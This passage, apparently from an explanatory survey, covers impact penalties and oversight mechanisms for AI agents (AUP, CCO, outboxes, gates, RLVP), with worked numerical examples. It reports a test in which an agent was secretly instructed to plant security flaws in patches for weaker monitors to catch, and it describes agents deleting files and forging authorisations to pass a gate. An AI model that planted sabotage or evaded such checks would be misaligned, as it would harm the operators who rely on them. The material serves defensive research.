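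The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, including leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss more elsewhere. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. When a person approved every request on the risky tasks, the average time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

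Cordon applies fixed rules and doesn't calculate an impact penalty, but its outbox would supply much of what is needed to calculate one. Until the program sends a message, an operator can cancel it with almost no loss, and so can safely score the whole batch first. The outbox shows who would receive what, which fills in the "who knows this" entries for the direct recipients, but it doesn't show what they will do next. Chen and colleagues say that Cordon cannot physically undo an effect it has released, and that services with effects it can't observe may fall outside its protection.

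Some actions can't wait until the end of a task. If the agent needs the supplier's reply before it can continue, the operator has to release the email early or have a language world model predict the reply. Releasing the email early gives up the protection for that email, while using a predicted reply makes the rest of the task depend on something that may be wrong.

### Pairing each step with a compensation

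For steps that can't wait, software engineers often use a saga, a pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensation. An online order might consist of reserving the stock, charging the customer's card and booking a courier. If the courier booking fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order, refunding the card and then releasing the stock.

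Systems for language-model agents differ in how they choose compensations. Kang and colleagues describe two examples. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensations when it plans the task. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity worsens. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* instead logs each action and runs the compensations in reverse order, without relying on a model's reasoning. This makes recovery more predictable, but a compensation such as a refund can still fail for reasons outside the program's control.

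Exact relative reachability handles compensation poorly. A refund adds to the payment history instead of erasing the payment, so the original state stays unreachable unless the designer leaves the history out of the state. AUP fits better, because the best way to do an auxiliary task can include asking for a refund.

The estimate then depends mainly on how likely the compensation is to work. Suppose the agent pays $400 to the wrong company, and a successful refund costs $12 in fees. If the refund succeeds with probability p, the expected loss is:

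expected loss = p × $12 + (1 − p) × $400

This is about $16 if p is 0.99, $51 if p is 0.9 and $206 if p is 0.5. A log of past refunds may give a reasonable value of p for a familiar supplier, but not for one the shop has never dealt with. The formula also leaves out what happens while the shop waits for the money, such as another bill it can't pay. Waghmare and Sufi make the related point that having a refund or delete operation doesn't prove that the remaining consequences are limited.

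Compensation can't undo the leak of the addresses. The shop can ask the supplier to delete the file and can apologise to the customers, but it can't check whether anyone has kept a copy.

### Services that support undoing

The companies that run the services could remove some of these obstacles. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose five features for services that agents use. The proposal is a research agenda, and their experiments, which compared ways of coordinating coding agents, did not test these features. For an impact penalty, each would turn something the operator now has to guess into something a program can calculate:

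| Proposed feature | What an operator could calculate | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier for all of a task's effects, so that the service can reverse them together | Which changes on the service the task caused | Whether anybody relied on them before the reversal |
| Tentative changes that take effect only after confirmation, or changes with a compensation | The result of an action before it is final, or the cost of compensating for it | Who loses out while the service holds the stock or money |
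| Changes that apply only if the data the task read is still the same | Whether an undo would overwrite later work | How to settle a conflict |
| A statement for each operation of whether it is reversible, and how | The length and cost of the undo | Whether the statement is correct |
| Cheap branches, which are separate copies of the service's data | How well the agent can do auxiliary tasks with and without the action | How people outside the service will respond |

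Branches would help most, because they would extend forking to another company's system. Tentative changes would help less, but a service could offer them without copying its data. The payment service would set the $400 aside and transfer it only after the operator had checked the order. The reservation is itself a side effect, because nobody else can use the money while it is held. Services would therefore have to cancel reservations that nobody confirms. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should wait, since an agent's task can legitimately take hours.

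None of these features would let the shop take back the addresses once the supplier has read them. A mail service could make an email tentative by delaying its delivery, as Cordon's outbox does, but the operator would have to score the disclosure before the delay ended.

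## Turning the scores into a decision, with a worked example

Once an operator has estimated how each possible action would change what the agent can still do, a program has to choose an action. The following example and its numbers are invented.

### Freeing disk space

A company's build server is running out of disk space, and a user asks an agent to free some. The agent has four options:

- report which files take up the most space and change nothing, which is also the baseline
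- delete the build cache, which holds compiled files that the server can recreate
- remove every file that Git does not track, including a settings file with the only copy of the test database password
- drop an old database table

The task score reflects how much space an action frees. The operator has also made copies of the server, carried out one action in each, and measured how often an agent then succeeds at three auxiliary tasks.

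| Action | Task score | Build and test the program | Prepare last year's sales report | Query the test database | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Delete the build cache | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Remove all untracked files | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Drop the old table | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The penalty is the sum of the differences from the first row. Removing the untracked files has a penalty of 0.30 + 0 + 0.55 = 0.85. The program then picks the action with the highest task score − λ × penalty, as in AUP.

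| λ | Chosen action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Remove all untracked files |
| 0.25 to about 0.48 | Drop the old table |
| About 0.48 to 20 | Delete the build cache |
| Above 20 | Report only |

At each boundary, two actions have the same value. Removing the untracked files scores 0.1 more than dropping the table, but its penalty is 0.40 higher, so the two tie at λ = 0.1/0.40 = 0.25. At λ = 2, the values are 0.54 for deleting the cache, −0.10 for dropping the table and −0.80 for removing the untracked files.

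The operator has plenty of room for error in choosing λ here, because deleting the cache frees a lot of space and removes almost no options. There is less room if the success rates are noisy. With only ten runs of each task per copy, noise would add so much to the penalty that the agent would typically stop deleting the cache once λ rose above about 1.6, instead of 20.

### When the estimate misses the damage

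Now suppose the estimator misses the settings file and assumes the server can recreate everything Git does not track. It estimates success rates of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.83 after the removal, so the penalty falls from 0.85 to 0.04.

Removing the untracked files now scores highest at every λ below 22.5, and reporting scores highest above that. Deleting the cache never scores highest, because it outscores removing the untracked files only at a λ above 30, where reporting outscores both. Raising λ therefore switches the agent from destroying the password to only reporting. The operator has to fix the estimate instead, for example by removing the files in a copy and then trying the database query there.

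A penalty can fail in the same way when the estimates are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. The system may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. A high penalty weight shuts the plant down, and a lower one risks toxic releases.

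### Choosing λ by hand

A value of λ can only be interpreted relative to the scales of the task score and the penalty. AUP often divides the penalty by the total attainable utility after the no-op, which is 2.55 in the disk case. This moves the boundaries from 0.25, 0.48 and 20 to about 0.64, 1.21 and 51, although the agent faces the same choice. If the designer mistakenly gave removing the untracked files a task score of 9 instead of 0.9, the agent would choose that action up to a λ of about 10, even if the success rates were accurate.

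Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be specified, but this does not give a value for λ. In practice, designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does the job. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the disk case with the overlooked file, this happens however small the reductions are. Lindner and colleagues also cite a 2017 warning by Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. An operator should therefore tune λ on copies of a system, where a wrong value does no damage.

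### Adjusting λ after each loss

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati proposed a method that adjusts λ automatically, called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). CCO uses their version of the AUP penalty, in which scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, replace the Q-values. After each decision, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

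new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

α is the loss rate the operator is willing to accept, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, so λ holds steady when one action in twenty does harm, which is the 5% target.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss over the first n decisions:

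average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

The starting weight is λ₀, and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks, but it can be weak at first. If an agent faced the disk case repeatedly, with accurate estimates, λ₀ = 0 and the same α and η, then λ̄ would be 20 and the limit after 300 decisions would be about 28%. The limit would come within one percentage point of the 5% target only after about 6,800 decisions.

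The proof assumes that the possible states and actions are finite in number. It also makes three assumptions that can fail on a real system:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The baseline action never causes a loss | Stopping halfway through a database migration leaves a shop closed |
| Every other action gets a penalty above zero | Emailing customers' addresses to a supplier may leave every score unchanged |
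| The program observes the true loss after each action | Nobody notices a missing backup until somebody needs it |

Overman and Bayati relax the last assumption. If the program receives each loss at most D decisions late, the limit rises by D/n, which shrinks over time. Random errors that average out to zero also matter less over time, but errors in one direction do not fade. If the check misses half of all harmful actions, the program can hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%.

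CCO does not correct an estimate that overlooks a side effect either. Suppose that, in the disk case with the overlooked settings file, somebody restores the server after each deletion. If λ starts at 0, the agent would delete the password 79 times in a row before λ passed 22.5. It would then repeat a cycle of 19 reports and one password deletion. This meets the 5% target in the long run, but the agent never makes the sensible choice of deleting the cache.

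Another of their results explains why. A weight of at least B/κ prevents all harm, where B is the largest task-score advantage of any action over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If removing the untracked files and dropping the table both count as harmful, accurate estimates give B/κ = 0.9/0.45 = 2, and at that weight the agent deletes the cache. The blind estimate gives B/κ = 0.9/0.04 = 22.5, and at that weight the agent only reports.

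### How well CCO worked

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software repairs. For each repair, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough patch. The quick patch was the baseline, and a patch's task score depended only on how many steps the agent had been allowed. In about half of the repairs, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how clean and safe each patch looked. Each copy was given the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project.

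| Policy | Repairs that received a bad patch | Repairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO came close to most of its targets, but its gain in useful work was small. Suppose an operator ignored the overseers and randomly accepted the unconstrained choice in one repair out of eleven, taking the baseline in the rest. The operator would produce bad patches in 5.0% of repairs, the same rate as CCO, and solve about 13.5%. CCO solved 14.3%, which is only two or three more repairs out of 300. Most of its safety therefore seems to come from choosing the thorough patch less often, and little from the overseers detecting bad patches. Always choosing the medium patch would have avoided every bad patch,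 because the medium patches never contained a planted flaw.

The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. In one game, a 10% target cut violations from 21.5% to 10.9% of actions. The average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, but that drop could be due to chance. In another game, the same target cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

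Adjusting λ helps most when the level of danger changes. Overman and Bayati also built a grid game in which an agent crosses cells inhabited by animals, with more animals in summer than in winter. CCO and fixed-weight AUP both harmed animals in about 22 to 23% of steps, but CCO earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP.

### What is left of attainable utility

Of these tests, only the grid game used attainable utilities as scores. The software test kept AUP's formula but not the attainable utilities, because nobody measured which tasks the agent could still do after a patch.

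With safety ratings, the absolute value also loses its purpose, which in AUP is to penalise gains such as those from disabling an off switch. If an overseer gives the baseline patch 0.6, one candidate 0.9 and another 0.3, both candidates get a penalty of 0.3 from this overseer, although the first looks much safer than the baseline and the second much more dangerous.

The proofs hold for any kind of score, so an operator could use measured success rates on auxiliary tasks. CCO would then be AUP with an adjustable weight, and the disk case shows what this version would calculate. Measuring success rates would take much more work than asking for ratings.

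### Why a long-run rate does not cover rare disasters

Overman and Bayati say that CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. One reason is that the update rule raises the weight only after a loss, so the first disaster has to happen before the program reacts to it. Another is that the loss cannot exceed 1, so if a bad patch already counts as 1, destroying a company's only database counts no more.

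Long periods without harm make the agent less careful. With the settings above, 100 harmless decisions lower λ by 1.5. In the disk case, this could take λ from 2 to 0.5, just above the point at which the agent drops the old table. Even with a strict target of 0.1%, an agent that runs 1,000 commands a day may do harm once a day.

### A weighted penalty or a hard limit

The operator can instead set a hard limit on losses and pick the action with the highest task score within that limit. In the disk case, the operator might reject any action that lowers the success rate of any task by more than 0.20. This excludes removing the untracked files and dropping the table, so the agent deletes the cache. Such a limit is easy to interpret, and a mistaken task score of 9 cannot outweigh it. But it relies on the same estimates as the penalty, so if the estimate leaves out the settings file, the limit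 will allow the agent to remove the untracked files.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (*Position*, 2025) argue that non-negotiable requirements in machine learning should be set as explicit limits rather than fixed penalties, partly because some of the available compromises are never selected by any fixed weight. Suppose the agent in the disk case could also compress old logs, with a task score of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.20. Compressing the logs beats deleting the cache only when λ is below about 0.29, and beats dropping the table only when λ is above 0.60, so no value of λ selects it. With a limit of 0.25 on the total penalty, the agent would choose to compress the logs.

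Ramirez and colleagues also give practical reasons for preferring limits to weights. In a replication of an earlier experiment, searching for the weight that would remove half of a neural network's connections took seven training runs, whereas a method that works directly with the limit needs one. A stated limit is also harder to relax unnoticed, since anyone can see that it has gone up, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. They still consider penalties suitable for soft preferences, so an operator could put a limit on the loss of a company's backups and a weight on slower builds.

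Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a combination of the two. Their program chooses the sequence of tool calls with the lowest total score. Each call adds 1 plus λ times the tool's risk score, which is 0, 1 or 4. A separate gate hides each risky tool from the agent until a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, the agent cannot see the tool for sending email until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

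On 182 simulated tasks, the gate kept unauthorised tools hidden at every λ tested, so the weight affected only how much work the agent completed. Surprisingly, the agent completed more at λ = 2 than at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the program planned risky shortcuts that the gate then blocked, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. At λ = 2, it planned the longer route through authorisation, which the gate allowed, and every task succeeded. The gate's protection depends on correct risk labels, and it collapsed when malicious text could forge an authorisation.

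### Filtering commands or training the agent

All these methods can run as a filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A developer can also apply the penalty during training so that the agent learns to propose fewer harmful actions.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) did this with fixed rules that detect particular bad actions, such as destructive shell commands. The agent received a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each bad action. On the shell tasks of TerminalBench, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way broke the rules 0.66 times per task, compared with 3.71 times for a model trained on task success alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per task instead of 4, so the penalties had not made it passive. It solved 9.7% of the tasks, compared with 12.2% for the other model, a difference within the noise. Because both models failed most tasks,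 the result is weak evidence about agents that usually succeed.

A penalty without a task reward failed completely. In a theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi penalised a model for every failed proof step and gave it no reward for finishing. Success fell to zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid failed steps is to attempt none. An AUP penalty on its own would create the same incentive. Li and Shi recommend three precautions besides keeping the task reward:

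- penalise specific actions that a program can detect, never a lack of progress
- give credit for the careful alternative, such as reading a file before overwriting it
- show the agent a few examples of careful behaviour early in training, because it cannot earn credit for something it never tries

Their rules detect bad commands but do not measure lost options. To train an agent on a measured AUP penalty, a developer would need to run every auxiliary task in two copies of the environment for each command. With three tasks, 10,000 training attempts of 50 commands each would take 3 million task runs. A filter needs these runs only for the commands an agent proposes during deployment.

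A trained penalty is also hard to adjust later. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) studied models that could answer "I don't know" and received a penalty of λ for each wrong answer. When the researchers trained a separate model for each λ, the share of "I don't know" answers varied by 34 percentage points. When they trained one model and stated λ in the prompt, it varied by only 8 points. An operator who wants a more careful agent may therefore have to retrain it, whereas a filter can use a new λ immediately.

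Writing the penalty into the prompt of an ordinary model is a poor substitute. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' results got much worse as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The models would have done better if they had acted on their own stated confidence.

Developers can replace the fixed training penalty with a budget. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, raises the weight on safety whenever the average safety cost exceeds a set amount, much as CCO does during use. But as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a budget for the expected cost does not guarantee that any single run is safe. An agent trained this way still needs a filter to block actions it must never take, although the filter should intervene less often.

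### Is harm too value-laden to measure?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a general impact measure can work. What counts as a harmful side effect depends on what people value, so a measure that ignores values will respond mostly to changes nobody cares about, such as processor heat or log timestamps. To track the changes people do care about, it would need a great deal of information about their values, and a designer who had that information could simply give it to the agent as a goal. A related objection is that no measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent able to do useful work.

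One reply is that a penalty can depend on values, as long as it is easier to specify than everything people want. In the disk case, somebody had to decide that querying the test database matters, but didn't have to list the ways an agent could prevent it. Deleting the settings file, changing its permissions and revoking the password all lower the same success rate.

This reply seems right for a particular system whose users can say what they need it for, but it doesn't justify using one measure for every system. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP can reflect a designer's values through the choice of auxiliary goals, but they consider specifying those values well enough an open problem. The reply is also weak for harms that don't prevent any task, such as disclosing customers' addresses.

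Another objection is that a company under competitive pressure has a reason to lower the penalty weight, which makes the agent more useful but less safe. In CCO's results, the agent solved 14.3% of repairs at the 5% target, about half the 29.0% it solved without a penalty. Better estimates could narrow this gap because the penalty would block fewer harmless actions, but companies could still switch it off.

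### How to judge such a system

A system that computes an impact penalty should do better than one that refuses every change. This comparison matters because rewards rose about as much when POLAR, the system that searches for a way to undo each action, refused nearly every change. If a system allows some harm, a lottery like the one above is a fairer comparison. The lottery takes the baseline at random, just often enough to produce the same rate of harm, so if the system does more useful work than the lottery, it must be telling good actions from bad ones.

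The system should also do better than asking a model whether to allow each action. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with a majority vote among the same ten overseers. The program adjusted the vote's acceptance threshold to reach the same target. Under steady conditions, the two methods had similar rates of bad patches. They then raised the share of repairs with a sabotaged patch from 20% to 80%. At a 5% target, voting let through bad patches in 18.2% of repairs during this period, compared with 6.1% for CCO. CCO adjusted faster, so its advantage may come from its update rule rather than from AUP's sum of differences, and a vote with an equally fast update might do as well.

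How well a model's judgement works depends on how it is used. On airline customer-service tasks, Li and Shi found that a model's criticism of its own work predicted failures better than fixed rules did, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.63 compared with 0.23. When they used the same criticism as the training reward, the model's task reward fell to zero. An agent's forecast of its own success is a weaker alternative, since agents tend to be overconfident.

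The table adds further checks. They are proposals, and an operator can run most of them on copies of a system.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Replace the penalty with a refusal of every change, or with a lottery | The agent does as much useful work at the same rate of harm |
| Ask the same models directly whether to allow each action | They allow as much useful work and as little harm |
| Remove something that a known task needs | The penalty barely rises |
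| Try a wide range of λ | The agent goes straight from harmful actions to none |
| Multiply all task scores by ten and keep λ the same | The agent starts taking actions that it must never take |
| Have people label a sample of blocked and allowed actions | Most blocked actions were harmless, or harmful ones passed |
| Count severe losses separately from minor ones | The developer reports only an average |

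The last check needs a lot of data, because even 3,000 decisions without a severe loss rule out only rates above about one in 1,000.
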